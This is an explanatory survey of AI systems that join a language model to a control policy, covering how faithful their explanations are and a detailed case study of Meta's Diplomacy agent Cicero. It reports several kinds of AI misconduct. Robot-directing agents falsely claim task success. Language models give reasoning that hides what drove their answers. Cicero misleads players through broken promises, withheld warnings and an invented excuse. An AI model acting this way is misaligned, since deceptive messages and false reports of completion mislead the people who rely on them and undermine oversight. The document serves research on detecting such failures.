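# Safety of systems that join a language model to a separately trained control policy

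## How a language model and a control policy are joined, and what it means for the words to be true

A composite system is an AI system with two main parts that engineers trained separately or in separate stages. The control policy chooses and carries out actions, such as moving a robot's arm, steering a car or making a move in a game. The language layer is a language model that explains those actions, commands them, or does both. The interface is whatever passes between the two parts, such as a sentence, a planned move, a list of waypoints or a vector of numbers. Because the parts learned from different data and towards different goals, the text a person reads may not match what the machine does or why it does it. This is a safety problem when people rely on that text to supervise the machine.

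A control policy turns observations into actions. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) denotes it π(a | o, l), a distribution over actions a, given observations o, such as camera images and joint positions, and a task prompt l. Engineers train policies in two main ways. In imitation learning, people demonstrate a task, often by steering the robot remotely, and training adjusts the policy to match their actions. In reinforcement learning, the policy tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Neither method needs a record of the reasons for an action. A policy that turns in the right places is scored as correct, whatever feature of the scene triggers the turn.

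Developers train a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. Many current models also accept images. Fine-tuning such a model on robot data to output movements produces a vision-language-action model (VLA), which can itself serve as the policy. Language models can also write a reasoning trace before answering or acting, describing what they see and plan.

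A control policy has motor skill but little general knowledge, so builders join it to a language model, which has learned a great deal about subjects such as kitchens and traffic but cannot move anything on its own. Language also gives people a convenient way to instruct a robot and to question it afterwards. Keeping the two parts separate is practical as well. *Large VLM-based Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey, reports that planner and policy can operate independently, and that many research groups design only the planner and use an existing policy.

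### Narrators, directors and models that plan before they act

A narrator describes or explains actions that it did not choose. Its input, which may be a log of the policy's moves, a video, or some of the policy's internal signals, limits what it can get right. Its words normally come after the action and do not affect it, although in Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy, the language model writes its messages beforehand, based on the moves the program plans. Builders often train narrators on explanations that people wrote. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that such training favours convincing text and does not guarantee that the text reflects how the model reached its decision. The explanations give human reasons, and nobody has a comparable record of the policy's reasons.

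A director gives the policy instructions. It receives the user's request and usually the camera images, chooses an intermediate step such as picking up the blue cup, and sends that step to the policy, which computes the motion. Because the director has no access to the policy's internal computation, it can determine whether an instruction worked only from later images or status messages. Its words affect the action only as far as the policy responds to them.

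The two models can be joined quite loosely. *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026) fine-tuned a small Gemma 3 model to break a request into low-level instructions, and separately fine-tuned an action model, SmolVLA, on the correct low-level instructions from a robot dataset. Gemma's output replaces the correct instructions only at run time, so SmolVLA is not exposed to Gemma's mistakes until it is in use. SmolVLA's training inputs also included the original request and the camera image, and either could lead it to a motion without Gemma's instruction.

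One advantage of an order in words is that a person can read it. Some systems instead pass a vector of numbers, which a person can't understand until another component interprets it. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, warn that both kinds of message may become outdated before the robot acts on them.

In the remaining arrangement, one model writes a plan and then acts. *WayTrace* (2026), a paper on urban navigation, contrasts two robot systems. Hi Robot uses one model to issue commands to a separate VLA, while π0.5 uses a single model that predicts the next subtask in words and then generates the actions for it. The planning and acting parts are less separate in a single model than in any other arrangement, since they share a network and much of their training. Both parts can draw on the same images, and the written plan becomes an input to the action. But because the images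 are also an input, the model can compute its action directly from them without using the plan.

How much a written plan constrains what follows seems to depend on the task. Jia and Mu (2026) tested this on text-only models in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They corrupted one step in correct worked solutions, cut everything after it and had the model continue from there. With numerical errors of the same kind, Gemma-2-9B reached a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school maths and 64.5% on harder multi-step arithmetic. On the easy problems, it hardly used its own written steps. A robot's plan may likewise affect a long, unfamiliar job but have no effect on a routine grasp, though Jia and Mu did not test robots.

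### Plausible, behaviourally faithful, causally faithful

An overseer can judge whether an explanation of an action is plausible, behaviourally faithful or causally faithful. A plausible explanation convinces a listener, whether or not it is true of the policy. A behaviourally faithful explanation matches what an observer can see the policy do. A causally faithful explanation gives the reason that produced the action, so changing the reason would change the action. Some papers call this last property mechanistic faithfulness, and *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) defines it formally in terms of interventions on a model's written reasoning.

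People's ratings of an explanation measure only how plausible it is. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Showing that people work better with explanations than without them doesn't establish that the explanations are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing, trust the right answers more often and do better at their task, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

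Comparing words with behaviour is more informative, mainly when the two disagree. If a model writes in its reasoning trace that the car will slow down, and the car speeds up, the trace is wrong and no further test is necessary. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the trace is right. Foutter and colleagues show that consistency between the scene, the reasoning and the action is necessary for causal faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model can write a fully consistent account while computing the action along a path that bypasses it.

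Finding such a bypass requires an intervention test, in which a tester changes one thing, such as the message, the plan or the scene, and sees whether the action changes as the statement implies. Foutter and colleagues give the example of a car that changes lanes and gives a fallen tree as the reason. If the tester removes the tree from the scene, the car should drive straight on. Few explanations will pass every such test, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, to be established for particular tasks and kinds of input.

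### A delivery robot that turns at dark tiles

In an invented example, a delivery robot learned to drive by imitating human drivers in a building where dark floor tiles mark the doorways. People tend to stand in doorways, and the drivers steered left to avoid them. The policy instead learned to turn left at dark tiles and otherwise drive straight on. A separately trained narrator receives the video and the robot's movements, and after every left turn it outputs "I turned left to avoid a person."

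An overseer takes 100 left turns from the log. In 95 of them a person stood at the dark tile, and in the other 5 there was only the tile. The narrator gave the correct direction in all 100 and a reason that fits the scene in 95. Most overseers would approve a narrator with that record and attribute the five misses to a poor camera image.

The overseer sets up the 95 scenes again with the tile in place and the person gone. If people caused the turns, the robot should drive straight on in nearly all of them, but it turns left in all 95. The overseer then covers the tile with a light mat and stands a dummy where the person was. The robot drives straight into the dummy all 95 times.

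| Scene | Action if the narrator's reason were true | Actual action |
|---|---|---|
| Person and dark tile | Left | Left |
| Dark tile only | Straight on | Left |
| Person only | Left | Straight on |
| Neither | Straight on | Straight on |

Almost the whole log falls in the top row, where the true rule and the false one predict the same action. More logs from the same building would not help much. A second robot that really does avoid people could leave nearly the same log, and a narrator that works only from the log would describe both robots in the same words, which would be true of only one of them. The difference becomes dangerous when the owner moves the tile-following robot to a building with pale floors.

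Results can also be mixed. If the robot had driven straight on in 40 of the 95 scenes without a person, people would be part of the cause and the narrator's sentence would be partly right. Changing the scene can also produce misleading results. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem for tests that delete or reword steps in a model's reasoning. The edited text may be out of distribution (unlike what the model normally processes), and the output may change for that reason alone. Similarly, the robot could react to a mat just because it looks odd, so a careful overseer would also try the mat on a pale tile.

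Text-only language models also misreport the reasons for their own answers. In the usual test, researchers add a hint such as "the answer is C" to a question, keep the cases where the hint changes the answer, and count how often the written reasoning mentions it. Barez and colleagues report that two models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, acknowledged the hint about 25% and 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports rates from 39.7% to 89.9% across 12 open-weight models. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that such tests may overstate the problem, but it also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) reports that models argued for contradictory answers to ordinary comparison questions at rates from 0.04% to 13%. In *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026),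 the model Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14, and its reasoning attributed the choice of *Phineas and Ferb* to the show's fame. The model picked that show in 30 of 30 responses when it was first on the list, but in only 4 after the researchers moved it to the end. Barez and colleagues nevertheless found that, of 37 recent papers on autonomous robots that used written reasoning, 14 had methods or safety arguments that depend on that reasoning being faithful.

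### Six ways for words and actions to come apart

An invented reason is only one kind of mismatch. The delivery robot, with a director added, can illustrate the others.

- An invented reason. The narrator credits a person and the policy responded to a tile. Comparing words with actions will usually miss this, and changing the scene finds it.
- A plan that changed after the system announced it. The robot announces the left corridor, a door closes, and it takes the right one. The announcement was accurate when the system made it. Policies add a delay of their own, because many produce a run of actions at once: Gao and colleagues illustrate a policy that predicts five steps and executes three before it takes in a new observation.
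- An order the policy ignored. The director outputs "stop at the lift" and the robot drives on exactly as it would have with no order at all.
- An order the policy failed to carry out. The robot brakes for the lift, but too late. In a log that records only the final position, this looks the same as an ignored order. To tell them apart, an overseer can keep the scene fixed and change the order. If the motion stays the same, the words had no effect. If it changes, the policy responded and lacked the skill.
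- A true but selective statement. The robot reports that it slowed down for a doorway, which is correct, and omits that a failing wheel slowed it far more. Barez and colleagues cover this with their requirement of completeness: a faithful explanation discloses all the critical causes, though it need not list every internal computation.
- A false report of success. The robot announces a delivery while the parcel lies on the floor.

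False reports of success are common when a language model directs a robot, partly because a completed movement is weak evidence of a completed task. A gripper can close without holding anything, and a robot can go through every motion of washing a cup and leave it dirty, as Gao and colleagues note. *From Language to Action* (2026) used the simulator's record of the world to judge whether tasks had succeeded, and found that some models reported success after failing. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), where language models control a robot by writing code, a system built on the Astra model claimed success on 15.0% of its failed attempts, and two systems built on Opus models did so on 34.2% and 26.8%.

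False claims of completion were much more common in *RUIBench* (2026), a test of interfaces through which AI agents operate robots. Claude Code ended 82.1% of its failed episodes by claiming completion, and Codex 70.9%. In a further comparison, telling the agent which individual actions had failed lowered the share only from 87.5% to 81.2%. The agents made most of the false claims without looking at the scene again, though the images they already had often contained enough evidence of failure. A fresh model that received only the final frames the agents had already seen recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's.

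## Cicero: a Diplomacy player whose messages are written from its planned moves

In 2022 Meta presented Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy against people and negotiates with them in ordinary English. A planner chooses the moves, and a separately trained language model, the dialogue model, writes messages based on a list of moves from the planner. Diplomacy players talk mostly about moves, and everyone sees the moves at the end of each turn, so Cicero's words are unusually easy to check against its actions. Researchers still disagree about what such checks show. Meta's team described Cicero as largely honest, while a group of outside researchers called it an expert liar.

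In Diplomacy, seven players control the European powers of the early twentieth century. A player who holds 18 of the map's 34 supply centres wins outright. Each turn, a player orders every army and fleet to hold, move to a neighbouring region, support another unit, or carry an army across the sea. The side with more support wins a contested region, and equal forces block each other, so a player makes little progress without a neighbour's help. Players arrange that help in private one-to-one conversations, and then all the orders take effect at once. Their agreements are not binding, so a player can promise support and attack instead, and the victim learns of it only when the orders are revealed.

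### How the planner chooses a move

In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues illustrate the system with an exchange in which Cicero plays Austria. Cicero asks Italy to support its move from Vienna into Bohemia, and Italy asks in return for support for a move into Bulgaria. Cicero replies that it has ordered its unit in Serbia to support the Italian move.

Before each reply, the planner predicts what every player will do. It starts from the anchor policy, a model that imitates human players. This model uses the board, the recent orders and Cicero's conversations to assign a probability to each complete set of orders a player might submit. A friendly message from Italy raises the probability the model assigns to friendly Italian moves, which is how conversation affects Cicero's own moves.

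A model trained only to imitate human players was easy to manipulate. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) describes a position in which the imitation model gave a 94% probability to England shipping an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, though England had not agreed to this, and the model switched to Belgium with a probability of 85%. In human games, people rarely write such thanks unless there was an agreement, and the model had learned that correlation.

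The planner guards against this by also considering what each action is worth. It uses a value function, which estimates the players' final scores from the position on the board. The value function learned by reinforcement learning, from games that the system played against itself without any messages. A planning algorithm called piKL combines the two sources of information. It assumes that each player i looks for the policy π_i that maximises

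U_i(π_i, π_−i) = u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ D_KL(π_i ‖ τ_i)

Here u_i is the player's expected score when the others follow the policies π_−i, and τ_i is the anchor policy. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL measures how far π_i departs from τ_i and is zero when they are identical. λ sets the penalty for departing from human-like play. When the other players' policies are fixed, the best π_i chooses each action a with probability proportional to τ_i(a) × exp(Q_i(a)/λ), where Q_i(a) is the expected score from action a.

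Suppose the anchor policy gives Italy an 80% chance of keeping a promise and a 20% chance of attacking, and an attack would raise Italy's expected score by 0.05. The predicted chance of an attack rises to 29% with λ = 0.1 and to 97% with λ = 0.01. Cicero uses a range of λ values, from 0.001 to 0.3 before some rescaling, so its predictions allow for both players who do what their messages suggest and players who do whatever raises their expected score.

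For its own move, Cicero picks the action with the highest value of u_i(a_i, π_−i) + λ log τ_i(a_i), with λ = 0.003. The second term favours moves that fit the conversation so far, since the anchor policy gives higher probability to moves that roughly match what players have agreed to do. If the anchor policy gives a promised move a probability of 90% and a surprise attack 1%, the term gives the promised move an advantage of 0.003 × ln 90, or about 0.0135. Cicero will therefore break the promise for any attack that raises its expected score by more than this, which is about a tenth of the average player's score of 0.143, on a scale where an outright win scores 1. The term can do little more than what Brown and colleagues note, which is to make Cicero prefer consistency with the dialogue when several actions have similar values.

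The planner also does not fully account for the consequences of breaking a promise. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that it considers dialogue only in terms of the current turn's actions and does not model how messages affect relationships over a whole game.

### From the move to a message

The team uses "intent" to mean the planned moves behind a message. The intent contains Cicero's own chosen action and an action for the message's recipient. For the recipient's action, the planner chooses the one that is best for Cicero among the moves that the recipient is likely to play and that people would plausibly discuss at that point. In the Austrian example, the intent includes an Italian unit in Tyrolia supporting the move into Bohemia.

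The intent also covers the next few moves, but to save time, a model that imitates human players fills those in instead of the planner. Cicero therefore bases its offers for the current turn on its plan, but its promises about next year on an estimate of what a human player would be discussing.

The dialogue model has 2.7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It learned first from internet text and then from 12.9 million messages in 40,408 human games on webDiplomacy.net. It takes the intent, the board, the order history and all of Cicero's conversations as input and produces several candidate messages.

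To learn to write from an intent, the model needed training messages labelled with intents. Records of human games show what players wrote and how they moved, but not what they planned as they wrote. If each message were labelled with its writer's eventual moves, some labels would contradict their messages, because some writers were lying and others later changed their plans. A model trained on such labels could learn to write "I'll support you" when the plan is to attack.

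The team instead trained an intent model to predict players' moves from the board and the conversation, using only a "truthful" subset of the games. To find probable lies, they used a dialogue model to estimate how likely a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" would be at the start of the next turn. They then removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores. When labelling a message, they cut off the conversation at that point and added a line from each player confirming the orders, so the intent model predicted moves as if the two had just agreed.

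The researchers checked the labels on 194 messages that they had matched with orders by hand. The basic method recovered the stated orders 77% of the time. This rose to 87% when they started from a model already trained on Diplomacy dialogue, to 93% with the added confirmations, and to 97% with the truthful subset.

The intent model learned from the truthful subset of messages, while the dialogue model learned from all of them, including lies. If a player wrote "I'll support you into Belgium" and then attacked, the label would normally be the support, not the attack. The dialogue model therefore learned to connect a message with the moves it claims, whether or not the writer made them. This is a sensible way to get text that matches a plan, but players rarely announce an attack to the victim, so few training messages can have had a hostile intent attached. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge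 that hostile plans sometimes gave the dialogue model an intent outside its training distribution. The connection between plan and message is probably least reliable when Cicero is about to attack the person it is writing to.

### What the filters reject

Before Cicero sends a message, 16 classifiers check it for nonsense, such as references to moves that never happened. In the league games Cicero later played, they rejected 53% of candidate messages.

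Another filter is meant to catch messages that contradict the intent. It estimates how likely Cicero's planned action for the current turn would seem to someone reading the conversation, first without the new message and then with it. If the message makes the action seem noticeably less likely, the filter rejects it. The team set the threshold using 1,013 messages from games with an early version of Cicero. Experts had found that 20 of these contradicted the intent, and the filter caught 13 of them (65%). It also rejected 24% of the others, so about 19 out of every 20 messages it rejected were consistent with the plan. The 65% figure is rough because it rests on only 20 cases and comes from the same messages used to set the threshold. The filter also doesn't check promises about later turns, because it considers only the current action.

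The last important filter estimates how a message would affect Cicero's score. Brown and colleagues compare the problem to rock-paper-scissors, where a player who honestly announces "rock" will lose. For each of eight candidate messages, the planner predicts how the recipient would respond and calculates how well Cicero's planned action would then score. If the scores differ enough, the system drops the worst three messages and picks at random from the rest. The team calibrated this filter to act about 15% of the time. In a comparison on 127 scenarios, experts who had a preference chose an accepted message over a rejected one 62% of the time.

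These two filters can work against each other. When Cicero plans an attack, a candidate message that reveals it will score badly on value because the recipient would defend, while a false reassurance could score well because the recipient might leave a region empty. The value filter does not measure whether a message is true, so only the contradiction filter would stop the reassurance, and it missed about a third of contradictions in the team's test.

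### How well the messages fit the plan

Two expert players rated messages from three models in 126 game situations to test whether intents improved the dialogue. The models were Cicero's dialogue model, a version that received the board but no intent, and a plain language model that received only the conversation.

| Model | Fits the board | Fits the plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model only | 61.90% | 76.19% | 20.64% |
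| With the board | 84.13% | 83.33% | 29.37% |
| With the board and the intent (Cicero) | 87.30% | 92.86% | 37.30% |

Of 126 messages from each model, 117 of Cicero's fitted the plan, compared with 105 from the version without the intent and 96 from the plain language model. The plain model had no information about the plan, so a message can evidently fit a plan by being vague or by discussing something else. The gain of 12 messages from adding the intent is therefore more informative than Cicero's total. The raters had co-written the paper and had picked the situations for being interesting, though they did not know which model had written which message. They rated the messages before filtering, so those Cicero actually sent may have fitted better.

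Bakhtin and colleagues also gave Cicero, playing England, three different plans in the same position and printed the resulting messages. When the plan was to take Belgium with French and German help, the model asked France to support the move, and when the plan was to help France into Belgium, it offered France support there. This kind of intervention can reveal causal faithfulness, and the examples show that the plan can determine what the message says. They are presented as an illustration, and the paper does not count how often the message matches the plan supplied.

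Cicero's playing record is much less informative about honesty. It played 40 games anonymously in an online league, sent 5,277 messages, and averaged 25.8% of the available score against 12.4% for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. But in simulated games against six copies of an agent that imitates human players, Cicero scored 32.0% with intents and 35.5% with intents and filters removed. Brown and colleagues attribute this to the imitation agents, which responded to the number of messages they received and hardly at all to their content.

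Later experiments support this. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 180 games among copies of Cicero, some of which could send messages and some of which could not. Copies that sent only messages about game actions gained an estimated 0.2 more supply centres than copies that sent random messages from old games, and the difference was not significant. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. Because Cicero can win with random messages, its victories are not evidence that its messages are true.

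### How a message written from the real plan can mislead

Cicero recomputes its intent every time it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays the latest one. Suppose it offers to support Italy while planning to do so. Germany then proposes something better, and Cicero's new plan is to attack Italy, which still has no reason to doubt the earlier offer.

Nothing in the system requires a correction. A separate model, with some added rules, decides when to write and to whom, based on the board and the conversations but not the current intent, so a change of plan does not by itself trigger a message to the player who relied on the old one. A person who had made the offer sincerely might also stay silent, but would at least know that Italy was now mistaken.

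The league's five-minute negotiations made the problem worse. To keep up, Meta's team ran the conversation with each player on a separate machine and updated the orders on another. A message from one player restarted planning in the conversation with that player, but not in the others. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero's messages could therefore be slightly out of date. For example, Cicero could write to England based on a plan that a message from Germany had already made obsolete.

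Messages can also mislead by omission. The value filter tends to remove candidate messages that would warn a victim, and the one that remains may be a friendly, entirely true remark about another part of the map.

Some false statements had little to do with the planned moves. In one test game, Cicero suggested that Italy move an army into Venice and later objected to the same move. The dialogue model also invented details about its personal life, because it had learned to imitate human players, who chat about theirs. The intent could not prevent this because it contains only moves. To reduce it, the team blocked about 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone" and "previous game".

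### The dispute over deception

In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed transcripts of Cicero's games and concluded that Meta's efforts to make it honest had failed. They define a system as deceptive if it systematically leads others to believe false things because this helps to bring about some result other than the truth. A system can meet this definition without having beliefs or goals of its own, as long as its behaviour regularly misleads people and this serves whatever the system was optimised for, such as winning.

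Park and colleagues' main example comes from a game in which Cicero played France. Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to help defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception and argue that a change of plan cannot explain it, because the agreement with Germany came before the promise to England.

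They give three further cases. Cicero agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops, then soon proposed to Germany a joint attack on England. Playing as Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement and, when Russia asked why, replied that it had expected Russia to attack first. After a technical failure took Cicero offline for ten minutes, it explained its absence by telling another player that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

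Meta's researchers, answering questions on Reddit in December 2022 as MetaAI_Official, wrote that Cicero does not always follow through on what it has discussed, because it may later choose different moves, but that it "does not intentionally lie". Noam Brown, one of the developers, was less categorical in Popular Science's *Meta’s new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world*, saying that "deception exists on a spectrum" and that the filters removed the most extreme forms because those did not help Cicero. According to the article, early versions were more openly deceptive and played badly.

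When the journal *Patterns* published Park and colleagues' work in 2024, Meta told the *New York Post* that its models "are trained solely to play the game Diplomacy", according to a repost of the *Post* article by Prophecy Update (2024). The reply limits what one can infer about Meta's other products, but it does not address whether Cicero misled people in the game.

The two sides are partly using different definitions. Meta claims that no component is designed to write messages that contradict the plan, while Park and colleagues focus on how the messages affect the listener. Cicero could fit both descriptions, since a system that writes from its current plan, drops that plan when it finds a better one and never corrects its earlier messages will create false beliefs and benefit from them. The value filter strengthens Park and colleagues' case, because it selects messages for their effect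 on the listener's moves.

The transcript does not establish the stronger claim that the attack was premeditated. The order of events in the North Sea case shows that Cicero did not simply befriend England and later turn on it. But Cicero replans constantly, so its plan could have switched to cooperation during the conversation with England and back to the attack after the next exchange with Germany. Or it could have planned to attack throughout, and the filter missed a reassurance from the dialogue model that contradicted the plan. Either sequence would produce the same messages as a deliberate trick. The result is equally bad for England in every case, but the remedies differ. If the plans were unstable, the system would need to send corrections when they change. If the message contradicted the plan, it would need a better dialogue model or filter.

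The girlfriend message was false and may have helped Cicero pass as a person, but it looks like the invented personal detail that Meta's team had already observed. The planner had no way to request it. The later essay *We need to talk about Cicero* points out that Meta's original article reported none of the cases in Park and colleagues' work. Bakhtin and colleagues did state, without giving a rate, that Cicero occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans.

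### Counting broken commitments

Wongkamjan and colleagues collected data in 24 new games on how often Cicero misled people and whether it did so more than human players do, which selected transcripts cannot show. Two to four people played in each game and copies of Cicero filled the other places, so people took 69 places in all and Cicero took 99. Unlike the players in Meta's league, these people knew they were facing an AI. They marked each message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and each message they received as true or a lie.

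To measure broken commitments, the researchers trained a parser, a program that converts text into a structured description, to extract the moves that a message promises. If player i tells player j that it will carry out an action, and the action is missing from player i's final orders, the message counts as a broken commitment:

BC = 1 if a_msg ∉ A_final, and 0 otherwise

Here a_msg is the promised action and A_final is the set of final orders. Agreeing to another player's proposal counts as a promise. The measure does not depend on the sender's intentions, so a sincere promise that the sender later breaks counts the same as a planned lie. It measures behavioural faithfulness, in the terms used for the delivery robot.

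| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to people | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.58% |
| People to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| People to people | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

On these figures, Cicero broke its word about half as often per message as people did. Experts checked the detector on 4,792 messages. It flagged 39, of which 20 were deceptive, so its precision was 0.51. It missed another 8 deceptive messages, so its recall was 0.71.

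About half of the flags are therefore wrong, which matters a lot when the rates are this low. The detector wrongly flagged about 0.4% of the innocent messages in the sample, more than half of Cicero's total rate. If it made the same errors on everyone's messages, correcting for them would widen the gap between Cicero and people, with rates of about 0.5% for Cicero and between 1.2% and 1.6% for people.

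The parser's errors may well depend on who is writing, but Wongkamjan and colleagues report them only for all senders together. The parser has trouble with conditions and with short replies such as "Sure", which people and Cicero may use at different rates. In one case a player promised to retreat if another army forced it out of Serbia, and the parser read this as a promise to move to Serbia. If 80% of the flags on Cicero's messages were correct but only 40% of those on people's messages were, the rates would be about 0.6% for Cicero and 0.5% to 0.6% for people, before allowing for missed cases. The comparison suggests that Cicero was not unusually unreliable about specific moves, but it does not firmly show that Cicero was more reliable than people.

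Counting by message also favours Cicero, because it sent about 205 messages per player per game while people sent about 107. Dividing the flagged messages by the number of players instead gives nearly equal rates of broken commitments per game, 1.3 for each Cicero and 1.4 for each person.

The measure also misses much of what Park and colleagues object to. It covers promised moves but not promises of friendship, and Wongkamjan and colleagues note that people often lie about alliances. It would probably not count Cicero's offer to defend England in the North Sea, which was conditional and named no particular order. It also cannot detect a warning that the value filter removed. Counting broken promises will therefore make a system designed not to reveal its attacks look more honest than it is.

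The players themselves thought Cicero lied more than people did, marking 14.4% of its messages as lies compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. But their judgements were poor. Experts reviewed 1,868 of the messages that people had received and found 12 lies. The players had marked 289 messages as lies, including only 5 of those 12. The players knew that AI players were present and became fairly good at identifying them, so the higher rate for Cicero may largely reflect distrust of a machine. They also admitted to lying more to Cicero, in 273 messages compared with 45 to other people.

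The planner may be more useful than players' intuition for detecting lies. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) used Cicero's value function to judge whether a person's proposal was too good to be true. A classifier that combined these values with the text of the message detected human lies more accurately than a fine-tuned Llama 3 model.

An overseer with access to the system could judge Cicero's own messages better still, because the intent behind them is a list of moves that a person can read. To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded the moves Cicero had planned before each negotiation, but they tested its promises against the final orders. With a log of the intent behind every message, an overseer could tell whether Cicero contradicted its plan as it wrote or changed the plan afterwards. In the North Sea case, the overseer could see what Cicero was planning when it offered to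 defend England.

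## Language models that explain an agent from its recorded behaviour

Cicero's dialogue model receives a plan before it writes, but many language models that explain an agent (a program that acts in a game or simulation) receive only a record of what the agent observed and did. Developers can attach such a model to almost any policy because it needs only this record, but the model has to infer the agent's reasons from it.

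### Human-sounding reasons in Frogger

In the arcade game Frogger, the player guides a frog across a road and a river. Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, trained a network to translate game states and moves into the kind of explanation a player might give. They called the output rationalization, an explanation of behaviour as if a human had performed it. People often cannot access the real causes of their actions and make up plausible reasons when pressed. The researchers thought similar explanations from a machine would be easy to understand, but acknowledged that a rationalization "need not accurately reflect the true decision-making process".

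Twelve people played the game while thinking aloud, which produced 225 moves with explanations. The researchers used these to write a grammar, a set of rules that generates a suitable sentence for any combination of the board before the move, the move, and the board afterwards. They then trained the network on the grammar's sentences. On new examples from three maps, it produced a sentence matching the correct rule 69% to 80% of the time, compared with 17% to 20% for always using the most common rule. These figures measure agreement with human reasons, because the grammar contains no information about the policy that chose the move.

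The other test measured satisfaction among 53 people, who watched three robots behave identically in a version of the game. One robot gave rationalizations, one announced its moves ("I will move right"), and one displayed numbers. The rationalizing robot ranked highest, and one participant felt able to "get into" its mind. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) later described this phase of the work as an existence proof that a network could generate such explanations.

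Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, trained a translator on more than 2,000 explanations from 60 players. In a study with 128 people, its output scored higher than randomly chosen explanations on confidence in the character, human-likeness, justification of the move, and help in understanding it. The participants watched moves made by human players rather than by a policy, so the ratings could not show whether the translator gave a policy's real reasons.

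The researchers also compared two versions of the translator, one that received the whole board and one that received only a 7×7 window around the frog, which was about as much as a reinforcement learning agent had needed to play well. Forty-eight people said the whole-board version gave them more confidence in the agent, and 15 chose the other. If the agent has only the small window, a whole-board translator may explain a jump by citing a distant log that was not in the agent's input, and people would probably prefer that explanation to the true one.

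### A decision tree between the policy and the words

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) base their explanations on the agent's own behaviour. They train a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action, to imitate the policy. A language model then turns the questions and answers that apply to the current state into an explanation.

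The first step is to run the policy π* and record each state s with the action a that the policy took. The second is to find the tree π̂ that best reproduces those actions:

π̂ = arg min_{π ∈ Π} E_{(s, a) ∼ π*} [L(s, a, π)]

Here Π is the set of trees under consideration and L is a penalty for choosing a different action from the one the policy chose. A tree that copies the policy imperfectly can reach states that the policy never reached, for which the tree has no training data. An algorithm called DAgger addresses this by letting the tree act, recording what the policy would have done in the states the tree reached, and fitting the tree again on the larger dataset. This requires a working copy of the policy, not just a log of its behaviour. The first version of the method, in *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), used only recorded runs.

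To explain an action, the system follows the tree from the first question to the final answer. A template converts each answer on this path into a sentence such as "room (2, 2) contains rubble". The language model, which needs no further training, receives these sentences, the action, a description of the environment and three sample explanations by a human expert.

The delivery robot that turns left at dark tiles can serve as a small example. Suppose it also stops when its battery is low, and a log of 1,000 moments contains the following:

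| Moments | Battery low | Dark tile ahead | Person ahead | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | Yes | No | No | Stop |
| 95 | No | Yes | Yes | Left |
| 5 | No | Yes | No | Left |
| 780 | No | No | No | Straight on |

A tree with no questions would always predict "straight on" and be wrong 220 times. Asking first about the battery leaves 100 errors, compared with 120 for the tile and 125 for the person, so a simple fitting procedure starts with the battery. For the 880 moments with enough charge, asking about the tile leaves no errors and asking about the person leaves 5, so the tile comes second. The finished tree predicts "stop" if the battery is low, otherwise "turn left" if there is a dark tile, and otherwise "straight on".

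When the robot next meets a person in a doorway, the path through the tree is "the battery is not low" and "there is a dark tile ahead". The language model might then correctly write that the robot turned left because of the dark tile. A translator trained on human explanations would probably have mentioned the person. The tree tests for the tile because the log includes five moments with a tile and no person. Without those moments, a question about the person would have fitted the log equally well.

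Real paths are much longer. One sample path from the prompt contains 32 conditions, most of them about rooms that have no rubble or do not contain the engineer, the agent whose move needs explaining. Two rooms on the path do have rubble, and the expert explains that the engineer is probably heading for the nearer one. The language model has to make similar guesses, so its explanation is an interpretation of the tree, which approximates the policy.

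### Explaining a search-and-rescue team

Zhang and colleagues tested the method mainly in a simulated disaster area of 20 rooms, where an engineer removes rubble and a medic rescues victims. Each agent follows one of three strategies: "Search" agents explore every room first, "Rescue" agents deal with rubble and victims as they find them, and "Fixed" agents follow a set route and ignore both. The researchers wrote these strategies as explicit rules, so they knew the real reason for each move and could check the explanations against it. However, a decision tree can probably imitate hand-written rules more easily than a neural network's behaviour.

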